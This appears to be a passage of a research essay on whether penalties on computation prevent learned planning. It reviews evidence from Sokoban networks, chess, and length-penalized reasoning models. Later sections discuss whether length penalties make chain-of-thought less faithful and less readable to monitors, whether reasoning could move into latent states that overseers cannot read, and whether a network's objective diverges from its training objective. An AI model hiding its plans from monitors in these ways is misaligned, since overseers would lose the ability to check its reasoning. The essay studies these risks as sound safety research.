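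At 25 years per generation, our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about 240,000 generations ago. Since then, selection could have added 240,000 bits (30 kilobytes) at 1 bit per generation, or about 144 million bits at 600 bits per generation. A list of the human cortex's connections would take 10¹⁵ bits or more, at least about seven million times the larger amount, so selection could not have determined connection by connection which computations were worth keeping.

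By contrast, a training step adjusts every weight, and Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. The adjustments all come from one batch of text, so they aren't 405 billion separate pieces of information, but the batch still provides far more information than a count of surviving children. Suppose it contains a million words (an invented figure), and each gives the network 2 bits it could not have predicted. A single step could then use up to 2 million bits, more than 3,000 times the 600 bits in Hledík and colleagues' illustration.

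People do get detailed feedback on their thinking, but from learning during their lives. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope estimates that culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do, even if it preserves only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns. A person who notices that worrying about a familiar decision wasted an afternoon can advise others not to do it. But this learning responds to lost time, boredom and fatigue, and people can't feel the tiny amount of energy a particular thought uses.

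### Evidence in both directions

Weak selection makes human planning poorer evidence about the effects of strong or precise penalties. Suppose an ancestor could have replaced an hour of daily planning during rest with a habit that worked just as well. Under the assumed conversion, the energy saved would have been just below the limit of what selection could act on, so selection could easily have failed to remove the unnecessary planning. If a developer penalizes long reasoning, every unnecessary step lowers the model's score. Random variation can hide a tiny difference in one batch, but it averages out over many batches, and the developer can raise the penalty. Training could therefore remove planning that selection would have left in place.

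The upkeep of the brain is different, because it was at least 200 times the limit. Schavemaker and Lynch write the fitness of an organism with a new trait as

1 − (energy cost) + (benefit)

with both terms measured as changes in fitness. For selection to favor the larger brain, its benefits had to exceed its cost, which was 1.1–1.7% of fitness under the assumed conversion and 13–18% under the growth model. The human brain is thus a clear case of a planner that survived pressure strong enough to matter. The pressure was on size, however, and planning was only one of the benefits.

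Where stopping to think meant losing food, even short delays were large enough for selection to act on, so people who planned needlessly would have left fewer descendants. People still plan when time is short, which suggests that planning was often worth the delay. But selection could act on these delays only through general traits such as impulsiveness, and learning may have largely determined when people stopped to think.

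Weak selection doesn't undermine Demski's argument about running time or the claim that planners can survive a strong penalty on size. But the human case can't support a prediction that planning will persist in a network under an equally strong penalty on each step of computation. If such a penalty removes planning only when its benefit is smaller than the penalty, the result depends on how much planning improves the network's performance, which researchers can measure directly.

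## Planning in networks trained by gradient descent under compute limits

Gradient descent can produce a network that plans even when extra thinking time lowers its reward. The clearest example is a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Newer experiments on language models show how performance changes when developers penalize long reasoning.

Some of these experiments show only that a network plans. Others show that it plans even when planning takes substantial compute, which is the evidence that matters for whether cost pressure prevents planners from emerging. The full safety worry also requires the network to plan toward an objective that differs from the one its training rewarded.

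### A network that learned Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes across a grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a few careless moves at the start can push one into the wrong corner and make the level impossible to finish.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on 900,000 generated levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. The networks received rewards for their moves, but not the rules of the game or a procedure for looking ahead. The best all-round design, DRC(3,3), is a recurrent network that carries a memory from one move to the next and runs its three layers three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of unseen levels. Another design, with a built-in way of simulating the future, solved 84%.

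Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. A planner should benefit from extra time, so they made the trained network stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of each level. This improved its performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. But a network could also use the time to recognize patterns on the board more accurately, without considering any future move. Later researchers had to look inside the network to rule this out.

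### Reading the plan and changing it

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC(3,3) network with 1.29 million weights for two billion steps and released it publicly. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for each box it took off a target and 0.1 for every move. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a similar network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

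Both teams used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity. One probe used the activity for a single square to predict the direction in which a box would next leave that square. If a simple probe can do this, the network must already have computed the answer. The probes of Bush and colleagues had only 160 adjustable parameters each, and similar probes given the board instead of the network's activity did far worse. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The box probe of Taufeeque and colleagues predicted at least 90% of moves 50 steps before they happened.

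To check that the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk either a short way or a long way to the boxes. Without intervention, it took the short way. They then added the probe's pattern for "never step here" to the network's activity along the short route, and a pattern pointing down the long route at its start. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long way and finished the level 98.8% of the time, against 27.8% when they added random patterns of similar size. In another 200 levels, they made it push a box the long way 80.6% of the time, against 4.1% with random patterns. These results show that the routes are plans the agent acts on.

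Planning also involves comparing possible courses of action. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could not find two plans represented in the network at the same time, or anything that scored one plan against another. In a 2025 follow-up, Taufeeque and colleagues found both. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, a few squares at a time. When a route runs into a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and erases it. If two routes lead from the same box to a target, both are active at first, and connections between them let the stronger one suppress the weaker. When the researchers removed these connections, both routes stayed active.

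Erasing the network's memory in the 59 channels that hold these routes cut the share of levels it solved by 58 percentage points, while erasing it in the other 37 channels cut the share by about 10. The network therefore works out where several routes lead and chooses among them, which is planning. But it plans imperfectly. On a series of long zigzag levels, it solved every one up to 15 squares wide and failed at 16, however much thinking time it had.

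### Pacing for time to think

The network can run through its layers only three times per move, and it loses 0.1 points for each further move. The penalty applies to time in the game, so it is more like the food a forager loses by stopping to think than the energy the forager uses to think.

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. This makes no progress and loses points, so Taufeeque and colleagues asked whether the agent was using the moves to think. They recorded 13,702 of these circles on medium-difficulty levels. Most began within the first five steps, when a mistake can still ruin the level. When they made the agent stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also replaced each circle with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves it would have made after the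 circle, for at least 30 steps.

The agent also tended to pace in circles when its plan was poor. On a scale where 100% means the plan perfectly predicts the agent's later moves, the plan scored 51% at the start of a circle and 68% at comparable moments when the agent was not pacing. The plan then improved by about 1 point per step during circles, compared with 0.6 at other times.

In a further experiment, the networks could also pause, which lost fewer points than a move. Networks trained with a pause penalty of 0.05 instead of 0.1 replaced many of their circles with pauses. This is strong evidence that most of the pacing was for thinking. But the total steps spent pacing or pausing stayed about the same, so halving the penalty did not lead to more thinking. The networks either had as much time as they could use or did not adjust their thinking to a change this small.

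Pacing lost points directly, but it may have gained more than it lost. This rough calculation counts only the 10 points for finishing and the 0.1 points lost per step. Suppose the agent has a 75% chance of solving a level in 30 steps, and otherwise keeps moving until the limit of 120. Pacing for four steps first is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success to about 77%. But training also discounted future points by 3% per step, so points earned 30 steps later counted only 40% as much. With the discount, pacing would have to raise the chance to about 85%. A gain that large is plausible only where the agent's plan is bad, which is mostly where it paced.

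The network may not decide to think in the way a person does. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was going in a circle did little better than always answering yes. The circling may come from a simple learned tendency to keep away from the boxes until the plan stops changing. People also seem to limit their thinking partly through such reflexes.

This is planning under a real penalty on time. It shows that a modest penalty need not remove a planner when mistakes lose a lot of reward, but not how large a penalty would. Guez and colleagues list a penalty of 0.01 per step in their appendix, a tenth of the later study's, and their network gained about 5% from extra thinking, compared with 4.7% in the later study. If both figures are right, a tenfold increase in the penalty did not reduce the network's ability to use extra time.

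### Tighter limits and longer training

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a one-layer network that runs once per move, instead of three layers that run three times. The smaller network still had a plan that a probe could read, and it paced at the start of levels. But its plans were worse at predicting distant moves, and it gained less on levels that needed a long plan. The limit on computation shortened the planning without removing it, as the middle view predicts. The network could also spread its computation over several moves, because it has a memory.

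Guez and colleagues found that the smaller network relied more on the levels it had trained on. When they trained both networks on only 10,000 levels, the larger network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, and the smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. Less computation may push a network toward relying on stored answers, although the smaller network also had fewer weights.

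Training gradually replaced some planning with heuristics. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, report that the benefit of extra thinking time appeared early in training, then slowly faded on easier levels but lasted through two billion steps on hard ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that, on the medium levels, the network learned better rules for when to think.

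These results weaken the critics' explanation that people plan because of the genomic bottleneck. The Sokoban network learned to plan without such a bottleneck, and the varied levels and irreversible mistakes were apparently enough for planning to develop.

The critics' argument about loops has more support. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network without recurrence, with 3.07 million weights, more than twice as many as the recurrent network. A probe could read a plan from this network too, but the network solved only 59% of medium levels, compared with 77% for the recurrent one. A loop makes planning easier to learn, but gradient descent can produce planning without one.

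### Look-ahead in other networks

The evidence from chess is weaker, even though the network is far larger. The version of the Leela Chess Zero network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) has about 109 million weights in 15 layers and chooses a move from a single board position. Jenner and colleagues showed that it looks ahead in unusually complicated positions, but they followed only one line of play and did not test whether it compares several. Sandmann and colleagues found that the network can also look ahead without acting on the result. The network works within a fixed amount of computation, but its training did not penalize it for using more of that amount.

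Language models also prepare for later words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. This shows that a model trained largely to predict the next word can choose a later word and write toward it, although choosing a rhyme involves little comparison of consequences. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the paper's explanations apply only to the prompts the researchers examined.

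Small transformers can also learn to run something like gradient descent on the examples in their input, as Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023. Suppose the examples are pairs (x, y) and the task is to find a number w such that y is close to w × x. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 adds

0.1 × Σ (y − wx)x

to w, where the sum is over the examples. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the first step gives w = 1 and the second gives 1.5, on the way to the correct value of 2. Each layer of the transformer can perform roughly one such step.

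Some researchers call this mesa-optimization because the network searches for the w that best fits the examples. But Taufeeque and colleagues point out that this isn't agent behavior. The network compares possible fits rather than possible actions, and its training rewards better fits.

Other small transformers have trouble learning to search. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained them to find a path between two points in a graph. Given the right training examples, the transformers learned a parallel search in which each layer extended the set of points reachable from every starting point. They had more trouble learning the task on larger graphs, and neither adding weights nor having them write out intermediate steps fixed this. This supports the view that search inside a single pass stays small.

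A network may also solve a planning task without comparing plans. The forum post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a recurrent network trained on 9-by-9 mazes and then tested on larger ones. The network filled in dead ends until only the path was left. This algorithm doesn't need to list or score candidate routes. We therefore can't infer that a network plans from its success at a task that people would solve by planning.

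### Penalizing long reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. They allow a more direct test of a penalty on computation, because developers can subtract points for each additional token.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes training Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, with a reward of 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of 0.005 points for every token. At the start, the model correctly answered 53.9% of the grade-school math problems in the GSM8K test and wrote 78 tokens per answer. After 50 training steps, it answered 35.6% correctly and wrote 29 tokens per answer.

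This happened because shorter answers earned more reward on average. Writing 49 fewer tokens reduced the penalty by 0.245 points per answer, while the fall in accuracy lost 0.183 points. On these figures, the average reward rose from 0.147 to 0.209, even though the model got much worse at math. With a penalty below about 0.0037 per token, the same change would have lowered the reward. As in the rule for when to stop thinking, training removed reasoning that added less reward than its token penalty took away.

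Larger models often produce more reasoning than they need. In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B with and without a length penalty. Training only for correct answers cut its average response from 9,250 tokens to 5,998 and slightly raised accuracy. The table compares this model with one whose training also favored shorter answers to the same problem.

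| Test | Tokens without penalty | Tokens with penalty | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 1,018 | 513 | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| AMC 2023 (high-school competition) | 4,134 | 2,850 | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 8,825 | 6,282 | 66.4% | 54.6% |

The model halved its reasoning on the easy problems and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. On the hardest problems, it cut its reasoning by less than a third and lost nearly 12 points. Good rationing would cut reasoning on easy problems and keep the reasoning that matters on hard ones. The model did cut more on the easy problems, but it still cut too much on the hard ones to protect its accuracy there.

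This may be partly because the penalty compares each answer only with other answers to the same problem. The shortest correct answer gets the largest bonus whether it saved 100 tokens or 3,000, so the pressure is as strong on problems that need long reasoning as on problems that don't.

Wang and colleagues also tracked how length related to correctness among a model's answers to the same problem. Early in training, shorter answers were more likely to be correct, which suggests that much of the extra text was repetition or needless checking. This advantage shrank toward zero as the penalty continued. Stronger penalties shortened answers faster but reduced accuracy more. The researchers then removed the penalty and instead reinforced the shortest correct answer in each group. Average response length fell to 5,133 tokens, and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.6% to 71.7%.

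Small changes to the reward can determine whether a model keeps reasoning. *ExpThink* (2026) compares settings of a parameter that controls how harshly training penalizes long answers. At the harshest setting, responses shrank from about 7,600 tokens to under 500 within 100 steps, and accuracy on AMC problems fell from about 55% to below 35%. At a milder setting, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to 2,600 over 364 steps, and accuracy rose above 65%.

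Accuracy and length are imprecise measures of how much a model plans. A written solution may compare several approaches, but it also contains arithmetic, restatement and checking. Heavy penalties reduced accuracy on hard problems, which suggests that they removed useful thinking, probably including some comparison of approaches. These experiments support the claim that reasoning can survive a real penalty, but they are only indirect evidence about planning.

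### Whether the remaining reasoning stays readable

Length penalties also matter because developers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something they don't want, and a model penalized for length might leave those signs out.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this on three open models with three kinds of length pressure. The first cut off any answer that ran past a fixed limit, the second gave the model a target length for each problem, and the third rewarded answers that were shorter than the model's other attempts.

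They measured how faithful the reasoning was by asking other models to predict what the trained model would answer on a related question, first without its reasoning and then with it. If a is the share of correct predictions, the score is

(a_with − a_without) / (1 − a_without)

A predictor that improves from 70% to 80% would score 33%, because it has closed a third of the gap to perfect prediction.

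In 11 of 15 cases, the score was significantly lower after training, mainly because the models had become less consistent, not because their reasoning left more out. Before training, one model predicted diabetes in every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and almost never in others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After one kind of length training, it predicted diabetes in 91% of answers for patients in that range, about half for patients just below it, and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. It still wrote about glucose, but its answers no longer reliably followed from the patient's glucose level. However, one model cut its reasoning by 65% and scored higher than before.

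The researchers also tested whether another model, reading only the reasoning, could tell when a user's opinion or a misleading hint had changed an answer. This ability mostly persisted, but it declined when training had compressed the reasoning very heavily. The decline depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's, not on its final length.

This is mildly reassuring for moderate penalties, but it may not apply to plans. Lewis-Lim and colleagues observe that a model can state in one sentence that a user's suggestion influenced it, while explaining a complicated decision may take thousands of tokens. A plan with several steps is more like the complicated decision, so a penalty could make it unreadable sooner.

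Developers could also save tokens by moving reasoning out of the text. *Selective Latent Thinking* presents its failed length penalty as a reason to do part of the reasoning in the model's internal states. Such a model might plan just as much, but nobody could read the plan without tools like the Sokoban probes.

### Whether any network had a different objective

Most of these experiments did not look for an objective that differs from the training objective.

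| Network | What it does | Cost of thinking | Difference from the training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Sokoban network | Compares routes and follows the stronger one | Each extra step loses 0.1 points | Its scores for routes leave out the penalty per move |
| Leela chess network | Looks ahead along at least one line | Fixed computation per move | None shown |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, writing rhymes | Chooses a final word in advance | Fixed computation per token | None shown |
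| Transformers that fit examples | Search for the best fit | Fixed computation per pass | None, since better fits are what training rewards |
| Reasoning models with length penalties | Write out their working, which can include comparing approaches | Longer answers earn less | None shown |

The Sokoban network is the only one that researchers claim meets every condition. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) treat the activity along a route as the network's score for that route. This score leaves out the penalty per move, so a longer route does not score lower. The agent usually takes the shorter route anyway, because the network extends every route at about the same speed, and the shorter one tends to reach its target first and suppress the other. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

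The mismatch is real, but it isn't clear that it is a mismatch of goals. The network's preference for short routes is in how it searches, not in its scores. If only the scores count as its objective, the objective doesn't account for the penalty, but if the whole process counts, the network acts in line with the penalty most of the time through a shortcut that takes little computation. Rohin Shah's doubt about whether people keep their goals separate from the abilities they use to pursue them also applies to this network, even though it has only 1.29 million weights.

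The network also shows no sign of skillfully pursuing a different goal in new situations, unlike the agent in Hubinger's maze example, which heads for the green arrow. Its failures look like ordinary incompetence. In one level, for example, it keeps trying to push two boxes onto the same target.

The shortcut resembles what Hubinger and colleagues expected from a time penalty. Following whichever route connects first takes less computation than adding up the length of every route, and it nearly always gives the same result. But we can't tell whether the penalty caused the shortcut, because a network trained without one might build its routes in the same way. Researchers could find out by training the same small network under several penalties and comparing how each version scores its routes.
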